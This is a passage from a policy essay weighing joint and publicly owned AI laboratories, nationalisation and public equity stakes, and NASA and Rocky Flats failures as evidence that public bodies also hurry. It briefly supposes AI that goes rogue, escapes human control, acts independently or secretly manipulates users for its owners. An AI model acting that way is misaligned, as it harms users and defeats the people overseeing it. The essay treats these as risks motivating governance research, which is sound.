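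Companies and governments outside the network would still be competing, however. Bengio wants the defensive systems to be smarter than the ones they defend against, which means working at or beyond the frontier. Even without financial pressure, the laboratories might therefore have to keep up with developers who were under it.

Supporters of a single project disagree with Bengio's proposal for several laboratories. If one of his laboratories built a rogue AI, or one of the countries stopped being a democracy, the others would have systems of similar strength to counterbalance it, which they would lack under a monopoly. Which design is safer depends on whether rivalry between laboratories is more dangerous than a mistake or abuse by a single dominant one. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) lists the concentration of power as one of three kinds of catastrophic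 risk, along with destructive acts by weak groups and loss of control.

### A laboratory that studies other people's models

A public laboratory could also work on making everyone's models safer instead of competing to build the most capable ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, calls this an AI Safety Project. The project would have large amounts of computing power, strong engineers and access to companies' models by agreement. The paper uses CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment, as examples, but proposes that companies and civil society take part as well as governments. Marcus's *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance* also favours a CERN for AI safety.

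Proponents expect a joint laboratory to do more for safety mainly because its members would share the cost of safety research, not because it would be more patient. Safety research benefits everybody, whoever pays for it, so each company and each country has a reason to let others fund it.

A small change to the race model shows how this could help. If new methods halved the speed a team loses for each unit of safety, a follower would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, which has the same effect as doubling the leader's lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The public laboratory wouldn't need a frontier model of its own, but the companies would have to use its methods.

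Ho and colleagues list two main obstacles:

- **Staff.** The project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can watch dangerous systems being built and may do their best work. Joint appointments could help.
- **Access.** Anyone who can examine a model closely may be able to copy it or work out how its developer trained it, so companies would be reluctant to let outsiders in. The project could limit its membership and divide up sensitive information. Some tests need only remote access, and research on a model's inner workings may not need the newest one.

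They didn't claim to have overcome either, and left open whether such a project would be the best way to make progress.

Chatham House, a London think tank, adds that the laboratory would depend on the companies for information and learn about problems late. Good researchers might not want to work somewhere that was always behind the companies, which could end up steering its work. Some harms also appear only once people use a model for a particular purpose, so laboratory tests would miss them.

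Still, Chatham House thinks CERN's constitution offers some protection. Each member state has one vote on the council and sends two delegates, one for the government and one for science, which makes it hard for any one country or industry to take control. CERN's status under international law also shields it from political pressure better than a national laboratory's would. And a publicly funded institute might be less likely to put profit ahead of safety research. That last argument is reasonable for an institute that only studies models, but it doesn't show that a public body building frontier models would be under as little pressure.

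### Europe's catch-up laboratory

In Europe, supporters of the idea talk at least as much about economics as about safety. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggests that a European institute could win the EU "a multi-trillion euro market share". The Centre also produced the most complete design, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose models, along with applications and hardware. It would start with EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

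Directors with a lot of freedom would run research programmes lasting five to seven years, on the pattern of ARPA, the American defence research agency behind the forerunner of the internet. Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the work, while in-house teams would handle anything sensitive. Three boards would oversee the institution:

- The Member Representative Board would have one political representative for each country, with votes partly weighted by how much the country paid. It would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about building larger models or releasing them. Companies could give advice but would have no vote.
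- The Scaling and Deployment Board would consist of independent experts who didn't answer to the executive director. They would advise on those decisions and check that staff followed the safety rules.
- The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose and publish part of what it found. It would also write a plan setting out in advance which extra checks would come into force as models became more capable.

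Petropoulos and colleagues would also reserve at least 25% of computing and staff spending for foundational research, such as understanding how models work inside and designing models with provable limits. They think money would otherwise drift towards quick results. A fixed share is a sensible answer to the worry that a public developer would use its freedom from revenue pressure to pursue goals other than safety. The share is well above Anthropic's estimate of 6% for its own safety work, but the categories differ, since foundational research here includes making models more reliable in general.

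The design does less to remove revenue pressure. Besides public money, the institution would take contributions from companies, license its technology and rent out computing power. It would give away its less dangerous models and license riskier ones to approved firms. It would keep the most dangerous on its own machines and sell access to them. Petropoulos and colleagues think these sales could bring in more than the institution's programmes cost, so the models that call for the most caution could also earn it the most money.

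They also require the institution to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one", and warn about falling further behind the United States and China. Brundage's idea, by contrast, is a project with time to spare. A European laboratory that stayed far behind wouldn't put pressure on the leaders, but it would have to influence them by example, as Petropoulos and colleagues hope in describing a "race to the top".

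A second European group wants something closer to the original CERN. CAIRNE, a confederation of AI laboratories, formerly went by the name CLAIRE, and CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* dates its campaign for the idea to 2018. In February 2026 Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of its board, credited CERN's success to six features:

1. An international treaty established it, which gives it legitimacy and financial stability.
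2. It is independent of industry, of any one country and of bodies such as the European Commission, and takes only public money.
3. Each member country sends both a scientific and a political delegate to its governing body.
4. Its funding is large and stable, and the treaty secures it for far longer than a government's term.
5. It concentrates people, money and equipment in one place.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a time and take what they learn back home.

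Hoos and Irgens accuse the European Commission of "playing with words". Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in Paris in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission has since compared its planned supercomputing centres and a bundle of research grants to CERN. Hoos and Irgens think none of these programmes follows the CERN model.

The Centre's blueprint wouldn't fully satisfy them either. It uses an existing EU legal form instead of a new treaty, accepts private money, and has no scientific delegates on its governing board. Petropoulos and colleagues defend the political board by arguing that AI is already a political matter, so a board that looked neutral would only invite covert influence. Bengio would presumably reply that government influence should be kept out too.

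None of the six features is about safety, because Hoos and Irgens mainly want Europe to stop depending on American technology. But the two about money come close to the conditions the safety argument requires, since a laboratory guaranteed public funds for decades by treaty wouldn't have to sell anything to pay for its next model.

### Would the leading developers join?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, whose author helped to draft an international call for limits on AI, makes the main objection to a joint laboratory. It argues that politicians might pay for a new European laboratory, but that this would stay behind the leading developers and do little for safety. It also argues that a pause in which the leading developers merge would do a lot for safety, but that they won't agree to it because their chief executives have too much ego. Even Mistral, a French company well behind the frontier,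 would resist being absorbed. The author would support a merger if a credible one were on offer, but thinks it more useful to campaign for binding limits with inspections.

At least one of those chief executives, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, likes the idea in principle. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes a January 2026 interview at Davos in which the interviewer asked whether he would support pausing the development of bigger models if all the other big companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, adding that it had always been a dream to collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. That answer doesn't address how to get all the other companies to agree, which is the hard part.

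Brundage anticipated the problem and offered both countries and companies reasons to join. A country would get access to advanced AI and a say in how the project used it. It would also spend less on military AI if its adversaries' systems became less important. A company might prefer the project to the strict regulation or nationalisation that could follow if the industry came to look reckless. Chipmakers and builders would gain customers, and some people would join because they thought it was right. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would offer members a stronger incentive, the advanced chips that frontier training requires.

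Some of these incentives have changed since 2024. After its share sale, Anthropic would have more to lose by pooling its secrets. Brundage notes that competition law makes no exception for safety, so companies would also need special permission from governments.

Brundage suggests starting small, so that no single step requires a leap of faith or puts anyone at a serious disadvantage. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would raise its share to 3%, and so on. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed.

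The early stages could last a long time. Suppose five equally large companies take part. When each has given 3% of its computing power, the joint project has 15% as much as one of them started with. It matches what each company has left only when each has given a sixth. Until then, the members can do useful work together on security and safety, but the project has no lead and nobody has more time than before. Once it draws level, it becomes a sixth competitor at the frontier. That may be less dangerous than it sounds, because the members might not mind losing to a project they partly own. But they would have to keep handing over computing power after that point, and each further contribution would weaken their own position in the race.

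## The case for publicly owned AI as a public service

Public AI is AI built or run under democratic control and offered as a public service, as a city offers water or libraries. Its advocates start from the question of who owns AI, whereas supporters of a joint laboratory usually start from its dangers. Advocates of public AI want everyone to be able to use it and voters to have the final say on how it works. Most of them also expect it to be safer than commercial AI, but few have explained why.

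The Public AI Network (2024), a group that promotes the idea, credits the phrase to Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, June 2023), they proposed that the US government build its own language models for anyone to use. Training one competitive model then cost more than $100 million in computing power, which governments could afford as easily as large companies. They thought the government could leave chips and data centres to private firms, as long as it controlled the models.

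A "public option" in American health policy is a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. Public AI models would likewise compete with private ones and set a standard that companies would have to match.

Schneier and Sanders also considered two cheaper alternatives. The government could buy models from companies, but then it wouldn't control how they were trained. Or it could rely on non-profits, but donors are fickle, leaders change, and the public has no vote on such changes. OpenAI, for example, had already abandoned its non-profit origins.

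They admitted that a public developer might innovate more slowly, because it would face more ethical scrutiny, more political constraints and less competition, but they thought wider access justified this. For someone worried about catastrophe, slower innovation would be most of the appeal, although a slow developer far behind the leaders doesn't make the leaders any slower.

### What public ownership would change in a model

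A publicly owned model would carry no advertising. Schneier and Sanders worried in 2023 about AI assistants that would know everything about their users while secretly working for the companies that owned them. Having no advertisers would remove one reason to manipulate people. It would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, though a developer that sells no ads has one less reason to rush its model out to as many people as possible.

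A public developer would also be open about its training data and use only material it had a licence for. This is mainly about fairness to the people who produced the material, but openness also helps with safety. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that when outsiders test a company's model over the internet, the company can watch what they do and cut off their access. The testers often can't tell which version they are testing, or whether it behaves differently when customers use it. With a fully open model, they have their own copy and can check.

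Openness doesn't make the model itself safe, though. Tan and colleagues say open models are often less safe than closed ones, because many are research projects that nobody has prepared for public use.

Political oversight might do more. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, from Schneier on Security, lists decisions that the public could influence, such as whether to train on copyrighted works, who gets access when computing power is scarce, and how to license models for policing or medicine. Only the licensing decision has much to do with serious harm. But a congressional committee could also ask how a laboratory had tested a model for dangerous abilities and demand an answer under oath.

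Voters might well want a committee overseeing public AI to ask about safety. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, cite an October survey in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI. The survey also found that 84% of voters thought AI threatened American workers, so a committee that followed public opinion might spend more time on jobs than on biological weapons.

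Public participation goes further than oversight by involving citizens in planning. The Public AI Network complains that very few firms seek the public's views or change course when people disapprove. Citizens are well placed to say what a service should cost or which languages it should cover, and they have as much right as anyone to say how much risk is acceptable. But they would still depend on the developer's tests to know how risky a particular model is.

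Most of these texts argue mainly for access, fairness and accountability. Tan and colleagues define public AI by four principles: public funding, public access, institutions that answer to the public, and commitments from private companies. Safety appears only among the commitments they want from companies. The network's three features are public access, public accountability and permanent public goods, which nobody can later take private. Mozilla's paper on public AI, as the Economic Security Project summarises it, recommends measures such as collecting voice data in more languages and supporting start-ups.

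The network does make one direct argument about safety. It claims that companies cut corners as they race to outdo one another, while public developers could work out high standards of safe design that companies would then adopt or governments would require. This is a good reason to want a public developer even if few people use its models, because a regulator can more easily demand a precaution once somebody has shown that it works and what it costs. But the precaution would have to work on much larger models than the one the public developer tried it on.

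### The Vanderbilt argument from danger

The most direct safety argument for public AI comes from *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), a paper written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University. Sitaraman and Pascal want the US government to own data centres, build models and hire the staff to run them, and to regulate private AI companies more like public utilities.

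Supporters of publicly owned AI argue that private companies spend too little on safety research because its benefits go to everybody. They say a government that takes catastrophic risks seriously should therefore do cutting-edge safety research itself. It would need its own frontier models, which public employees and independent researchers could build and test.

They then imagine that a model turns out to have dangerous abilities nobody expected. They would rather public employees met it first, for three reasons:

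- Government staff would probably be working in a closed, classified facility, which would make the system easier to contain.
- Companies have an incentive to release a model before they have tested it enough.
- The government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets.

State secrets are the closest comparison to model weights, because a thief can copy either without removing the original, and the owner may not notice. Governments have lost many secrets this way.

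The classified facility is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the movement. Schneier and Sanders want public models to be open and transparent, and outsiders can't check a model they aren't allowed to know about. A government could publish its ordinary models and keep the most dangerous ones secret, but then the public would see least of the models that most needed checking. Sitaraman and Pascal would rely on political appointees, Congress and the press to hold the laboratory to account, but the press, at least, would have trouble getting access.

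The regulatory half of their plan could make AI development less safe. They would stop chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers from owning one another, and make infrastructure companies serve all customers on equal terms, so that more firms could compete. In the race model, adding teams usually reduces safety. The public laboratory might be able to take its time while the companies around it had to hurry more than before.

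Sitaraman and Pascal also want the United States to stay ahead of China, and they call for a "sprint" to build public AI. Having no shareholders would help such a laboratory prioritize safety only if the sprint didn't put it under the same time pressure.

### National laboratories

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to go public, but technology stocks were falling. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders suggested that investors might decide the two companies were worth very little, because new models lose their value within months, the best ones are similar, and competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. They argued that the government should nationalise the companies if they failed.

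It would then split each company's work in two:

- **Innovation.** The researchers and engineers who develop new models would work in something like the existing national laboratories, with Congress overseeing them.
- **Computing.** The data centres would become utilities, like public electricity or water companies, with local or regional owners. Regulators would balance the fees they charged against the money they needed for new equipment.

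Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would get civil-service pay, which might drive many of them away.

The split could matter a great deal for safety. A laboratory funded by Congress gets the same money whether or not anyone uses its newest model, so it could spend another six months on testing and still pay its staff. The utility, by contrast, would have to keep its expensive data centres busy to pay for them, so it would still face some revenue pressure. Whether that pressure reached the researchers would depend on how much say the utility had over releases.

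Schneier and Sanders would also replace the companies' competing training runs with limits based on the cost and benefit to the public. This part of the plan comes closest to safety effort, because the laboratories could decide that the next model wasn't worth building. But their stated aims are to save resources and reduce environmental damage. They regard artificial general intelligence as a fanciful goal and want the laboratories to work on useful tools instead. Someone who fears artificial general intelligence might welcome the same limit, but would want it to depend on danger. A limit that depends mostly on cost would loosen as training became cheaper, however dangerous the models were.

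The other companies would also still be racing. Suppose five teams are competing, with skill spread evenly as in the race model, and the two nationalised ones drop out. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the average risk of disaster then falls from 83% to 75% if the remaining teams hate to lose, and from 67% to 53% if their enmity is half as strong. That is a real improvement, but three teams would still push one another to take risks.

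The market hasn't rejected Anthropic so far, as its record share sale showed. Schneier and Sanders have since offered the Democrats a broader platform of curbing the power of the big technology companies, building AI that works for everyone, and giving people control over where it is used. The problems they say politicians have neglected include inequality, universal access and the exploitation of workers and consumers, but not catastrophe.

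### Seizing the companies

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalizing them without waiting for a crash, mostly because he thinks AI is dangerous. He points to a bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Ackerman considers AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich people shouldn't own it.

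Some readers took this as a call for a bailout. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners should get nothing. He suggested using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, so the owners would sue.

The price a government pays for an AI company matters for safety as well as for the owners. A government that paid anything like OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would want the money back, most obviously by selling more AI. It could avoid this problem by confiscating the company or by waiting until the shares are nearly worthless.

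Ackerman's comparison of AI with weapons is a better argument for taking AI away from its present owners than for trusting governments with it. Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, but they also built tens of thousands of them while racing one another.

### Why owning half the shares keeps the profit motive

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes something that sounds similar but works very differently. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues mainly that AI learned from humanity's collective knowledge, so its profits should benefit everyone, and that a handful of billionaires shouldn't control something so important. He also mentions the fear that AI smarter than humans could act independently, with "potentially catastrophic consequences".

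The resulting bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office says the public must be able to slow AI down and estimates that the fund could initially pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year.

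That payment brings back the profit motive. BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, reports that the fund would pay out 5% of its average market value each year. On $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. If the commission made the companies hold back their next models for a year and their shares fell by a fifth, each person would get about $200 less a year once the average reflected the fall, and a family of four would lose about $800. The commission would have to explain this to voters, who would notice a smaller payment more easily than an averted disaster.

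If a laboratory funded by Congress cancels a model, taxpayers lose the use of the model and the money they spent on it, but nobody's income depends on the laboratory's market value. Congress might still cut the laboratory's budget or press it to hurry for other reasons, but the laboratory wouldn't earn more by releasing a model sooner.

Even full public ownership wouldn't help if the company still had to live off its customers.

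*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security by Schneier and Sanders, who support the senator's goals, makes a similar objection. If the fund owned part of the chipmaker Nvidia, its managers would want Nvidia to sell more chips, as private investors do. The government would be tempted to relax regulations and encourage people to use AI whether or not it was appropriate. They cite Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but, in their view, hasn't made those companies greener. But Norway also earns a lot from its own oil and gas, so it might be reluctant to act on climate change even without the shares.

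They would rather tax the companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and build public models separately. A tax also gives the government an interest in the industry's growth, since more data centres mean more revenue. That interest would probably be weaker than if the government owned shares, because revenue from an energy tax doesn't rise with share prices and nobody gets a yearly payment tied to a company's value.

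The best defence of the 50% stake is that shares come with votes as well as profits. With half the votes and half the board, the public could block a reckless decision but couldn't pass a careful one on its own. American Action Forum reports that the bill directs the commission to promote public safety, along with workers' welfare, fair competition and other goals. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) say public shareholders have helped keep jobs at Volkswagen and Renault from moving abroad. These cases suggest a public stake can change what a company does, at least when voters can easily see the result.

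The stake could also ease the race between the companies, because a fund that owned half of every large American AI company would have little reason to care which one won. If each company gave its public and private owners equal weight, its enmity towards the others might halve, much as it would under a pledge to give away half the prize, and the leader could maintain up to twice as much safety. So the stake might make companies less afraid of losing to one another even though it leaves the profit motive in place. It would not reduce their fear of losing to Chinese rivals, however, and the bill's instruction to promote fair competition works against this effect.

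Some companies like the general idea. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed donating shares to a public fund, and that President Trump is interested in government stakes. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman told the senator 50% was too much. Schneier and Sanders suspect that the companies expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up in shares. A small donated stake would provide the public payments but little power to stop a release, which is the worst combination for safety.

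### When the government is the danger

All these plans would give more power over AI to governments, which can abuse it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects government control altogether. The plans' advocates accept part of the criticism. Sitaraman and Pascal mention the US government's surveillance of civil rights leaders and its bulk collection of data. Schneier and Sanders, in *How to build AI for democracy*, call public AI "no panacea" and warn that a government could use it to oppress its citizens.

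Supporters of public AI mainly reply that it would exist alongside private AI, so people who distrusted either the government's model or the companies' models could use the other. Voters can also remove a government, whereas most people have no say in who runs a company.

This addresses fears of a government monopoly on chatbots better than fears of surveillance, because someone the police are watching with a public model can't escape by switching to a private one. To limit surveillance, Sitaraman and Pascal propose strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

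Allowing private AI companies to continue also limits what a public developer can do for safety, because they would keep competing and the public developer would be one more competitor. It might make them safer by competing on safety, but only where customers could tell which products were safer.

The reply is also harder for supporters of nationalisation to make. If the government took over only OpenAI and Anthropic, private developers such as Google and Meta would remain. If it took over the whole industry, no private models would remain alongside the public ones.

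Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the company had been a federal laboratory, its managers would have been refusing their own superiors, and they would probably have needed an act of Congress or a court ruling to back them up.

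## The objection that public bodies hurry and cut corners too

This objection challenges the third premise of the argument for public-interest developers, that nothing as strong replaces market pressure. Governments have many reasons to tell a laboratory to hurry, and critics can point to disasters at agencies that had no shareholders.

### What can take the place of revenue

Most public bodies get their money one year at a time. A laboratory can more easily impress the legislators who decide whether to fund it again with a finished model, even a mediocre one, than with a year spent testing a model it hasn't released. When money runs short, managers also tend to cut whatever outsiders won't miss, and extra testing is easier to cut than the model itself.

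Politicians also set deadlines. Suppose a minister has promised a national model in time for a summit, and testers find a problem two weeks before. To delay the release, the laboratory's director would have to ask the minister to break a public promise, and may well decide that the problem can wait for the next version.

National rivalry makes every round of tests look like a delay that helps the enemy. It can also shift the burden of proof. Normally the people who want to release a model should show that it is safe, but in a race the people who want to wait may have to show that it is dangerous, which is much harder to do in advance.

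Prestige can make people hurry even when they aren't competing with a rival state. An agency famous for one success wants another. Staff who believe they are the best in the world at something may also see little point in taking advice about it.

When people want to hide failures, the person in charge may not learn about them. For example, a tester might report a worrying result to a manager whose career depends on the project. The manager might call it minor and deal with it quietly, so the director, who would have delayed the release, never hears about it.

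Companies face most of these pressures too. To refute the third premise, a critic has to show that budgets, ministers and rivalry put enough extra pressure on a public body to roughly make up for the lack of pressure from customers and investors.

### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer's argument, which the R Street Institute published in June 2026, is mainly economic. He thinks markets reveal which ideas work by letting firms try, fail and try again. Under government ownership, he argues, officials would decide which firms to support and which uses to allow, and companies would compete for the officials' favour.

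Thierer relies mainly on Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Carter asked to help fix the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. Kahn had written that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to confuse the public's interest with that of the companies it relies on. He found that this had gone so far at the board that he helped to abolish it. Thierer also cites OECD reports on political meddling in state-owned companies, and a recent American case in which the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel's partnership with Nippon Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

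Very little of Thierer's argument is about safety, and he doesn't claim that public developers have more accidents. He expects government ownership to bring reviews, licences and compliance rules that slow everything down, which a reader who is afraid of AI might see as an advantage.

Still, his examples could weaken the third premise more than he acknowledges. If Kahn was right about a board that only regulated airlines, a government that owned an AI laboratory would find it even harder to tell the public's interest from the laboratory's. Politicians who keep a steel plant open because voters work there might also stop a laboratory from withdrawing a model that millions of voters use.

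Thierer also says the United States is in a global race for leadership in computing and would lose its lead under government control. If an administration agreed with him about the race but set up a public laboratory anyway, it would have a reason to rush the laboratory's work.

### Public projects that exist to win

Many proposals for public AI already include a reason to hurry. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Sitaraman and Pascal call for a sprint. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a European institution that would have to improve Europe's competitiveness from its first day. NetChoice, an industry group that opposes federal stakes in AI companies, reports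 that supporters present such stakes partly as a way to outcompete America's adversaries.

Sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign companies, is a weaker reason to hurry. A government that only wants a model its hospitals can fall back on doesn't need to be first and can wait a year for a safer one. But if foreign models improve quickly, the hospitals will prefer them, and the national model will have to catch up to be useful.

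A public AI project can promise safety researchers that it will slow down and finance ministries that it will catch up, but eventually a test will go badly and it will have to break one of those promises. The ministries fund the project, so it will probably break the one it made to the researchers.

### Challenger

NASA has no owners expecting a profit, but it lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts. Official inquiries examined both losses in detail.

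Two boosters helped lift each shuttle. A private company, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would drop to about 22°F overnight and reach only about 26°F by launch time. On the coldest earlier flight the O-rings had been at 53°F, and hot gas had leaked past some of them. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

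That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, told NASA by telephone that the company advised against launching below 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, heard testimony about what happened next:

1. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he wouldn't launch against it.
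2. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under such a rule NASA might not fly until April.
3. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening.
4. The most senior manager in the room told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then settled the matter without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

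Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove it would fail, and he couldn't. The launch director and the two top managers of the shuttle programme never heard about the argument. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, and all seven people aboard died.

NASA's safety staff might have spoken up, but nobody had invited them to the call. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety, had one person who spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle and another who spent a tenth. At Marshall, the safety director answered to the head of the department that developed the hardware. Mulloy had also put a formal hold on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. His superiors in the shuttle programme didn't know about the hold or the waivers.

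The Rogers Commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for Challenger to launch that day. The pressure had built up over years. NASA had promised that the shuttle would make space travel routine and economical, which meant flying often, and it planned 24 flights a year by 1990. Nine flights in 1985 had already stretched it badly. Many contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. Budget cuts had taken $83 million from the $285 million managers wanted for spare parts and other support, so technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready.

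Critics of public AI can fairly cite all this, but Challenger is weaker evidence against the third premise than it looks, because NASA and its contractor Thiokol were both under revenue pressure. NASA was selling launches to satellite companies, and the Commission traced part of the hurry to NASA's promises to those customers. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer", namely NASA. A public AI laboratory with paying customers, such as the one Petropoulos and colleagues designed, would face the same kind of pressure.

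### Columbia

After the Challenger accident, President Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites, so the loss of Columbia on 1 February 2003 is a better test of what happens without commercial customers.

NASA was short of money because the end of the Cold War had removed the best argument for its budget, and its leaders tried to keep every programme going for less. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that NASA cover overruns on the International Space Station from its human space flight budget, which meant mostly from the shuttle's share. In 1997 alone NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

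According to the World Socialist Web Site's (2003) summary of the Board's findings, the Bush administration then told NASA to show that it could finish the station's first phase by 19 February 2004, and the schedule packed four launches into the five months before that date. SpaceRef's *Beyond the Widget* (2004), an article by a member of the Board, describes a screen saver that circulated at NASA with a clock counting down to the deadline.

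Meanwhile, insulating foam kept falling off the shuttle's fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that it came off one spot on about a tenth of all flights. In October 2002 a piece gouged one of the boosters. Managers then classified foam loss as an "accepted risk" and cleared the next flight. One of the slides they relied on contained the incorrect claim that the design of that part of the tank hadn't changed. The Board thought the station's schedule seemed to have influenced them, because a delay would have made the deadline impossible to meet.

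On Columbia's last flight, two launches after the booster strike, foam hit the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage taken in orbit, but managers decided against getting any. They also didn't have the crew inspect the wing, although NASA had done that in 1988 after a similar strike on another shuttle. The wing failed on the way home, and seven more astronauts died.

*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the Board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager told the Board there had been no schedule pressure, while everyone lower down reported a lot of it. Asking the directors of a public AI laboratory whether they feel rushed may therefore not reveal the pressure on their staff.

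NASA had reason to know the danger. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if 98% of shuttle flights succeeded, the chance of losing one within 34 flights was about even. Yet in 2001 a senior official testified that NASA had cut the risk more than fivefold. Columbia was the second shuttle lost in 113 flights, a success rate of 98.2%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put much of the blame on a culture left over from the Moon landings, when NASA had seemed a "perfect place" and its staff had grown unused to accepting criticism.

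In the shuttle accidents, the pressure came from politicians, budgets and pride. Supporters of public AI could reply that NASA had too little money for what it had promised, and that a better-funded laboratory could take its time. But legislators set a public laboratory's budget and can change it every year. A more convincing reply is that a shuttle has to fly to be useful, while a laboratory can study a model for years without releasing it, though this works only if the laboratory's sponsors are content with research. Neither accident shows that a private operator would have done better.

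### Rocky Flats

The public learned what had gone wrong at NASA within months of each accident. The US nuclear weapons complex kept its failures quiet for much longer, and outsiders had little power to investigate it until the 1980s.

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The government owned it, and Dow Chemical and later Rockwell International ran it under contract. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose role eventually passed to the Department of Energy, needed the weapons and also judged the plant's safety. Congress gave civilian nuclear power a separate regulator in 1975 but left the weapons plants to regulate themselves.

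Plutonium caught fire at the plant in 1957 and again in 1969. Between the fires, thousands of drums of contaminated oil leaked into an open field, and the wind carried plutonium beyond the fence. Most residents learned of the contamination only after independent scientists tested the soil following the 1969 fire. The Atomic Energy Commission then explained that the plutonium had come mainly from the drum leak, which it had not announced.

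The Department of Energy maintained that ordinary hazardous-waste law didn't cover its weapons plants, until a federal court ruled in 1984 that it did. In June 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Soon after the raid, the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, conceded that the department had long treated making weapons and protecting health and the environment as incompatible aims. He also made more than half of the contractors' bonuses depend on safety and environmental performance.

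Rockwell was working for profit, so Rocky Flats isn't a pure example of public operation. But the department wrote the contracts, set the production targets and judged the results, and it had no competitor threatening to take its customers. The department was competing with the Soviet Union, and its work was secret.

Secrecy is the part most likely to recur with AI. The same rules that protect a warhead's design also hide a leaking drum, and the classified facility that Sitaraman and Pascal propose would make a failed safety test just as easy to hide.

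### What a state might do in an AI race

No government has yet raced to build the most capable AI, but several writers have worked out what might happen if one did. Katzke and Futerman start from the belief, held by supporters of a race, that whoever first builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) will be able to defeat any other country's armed forces.

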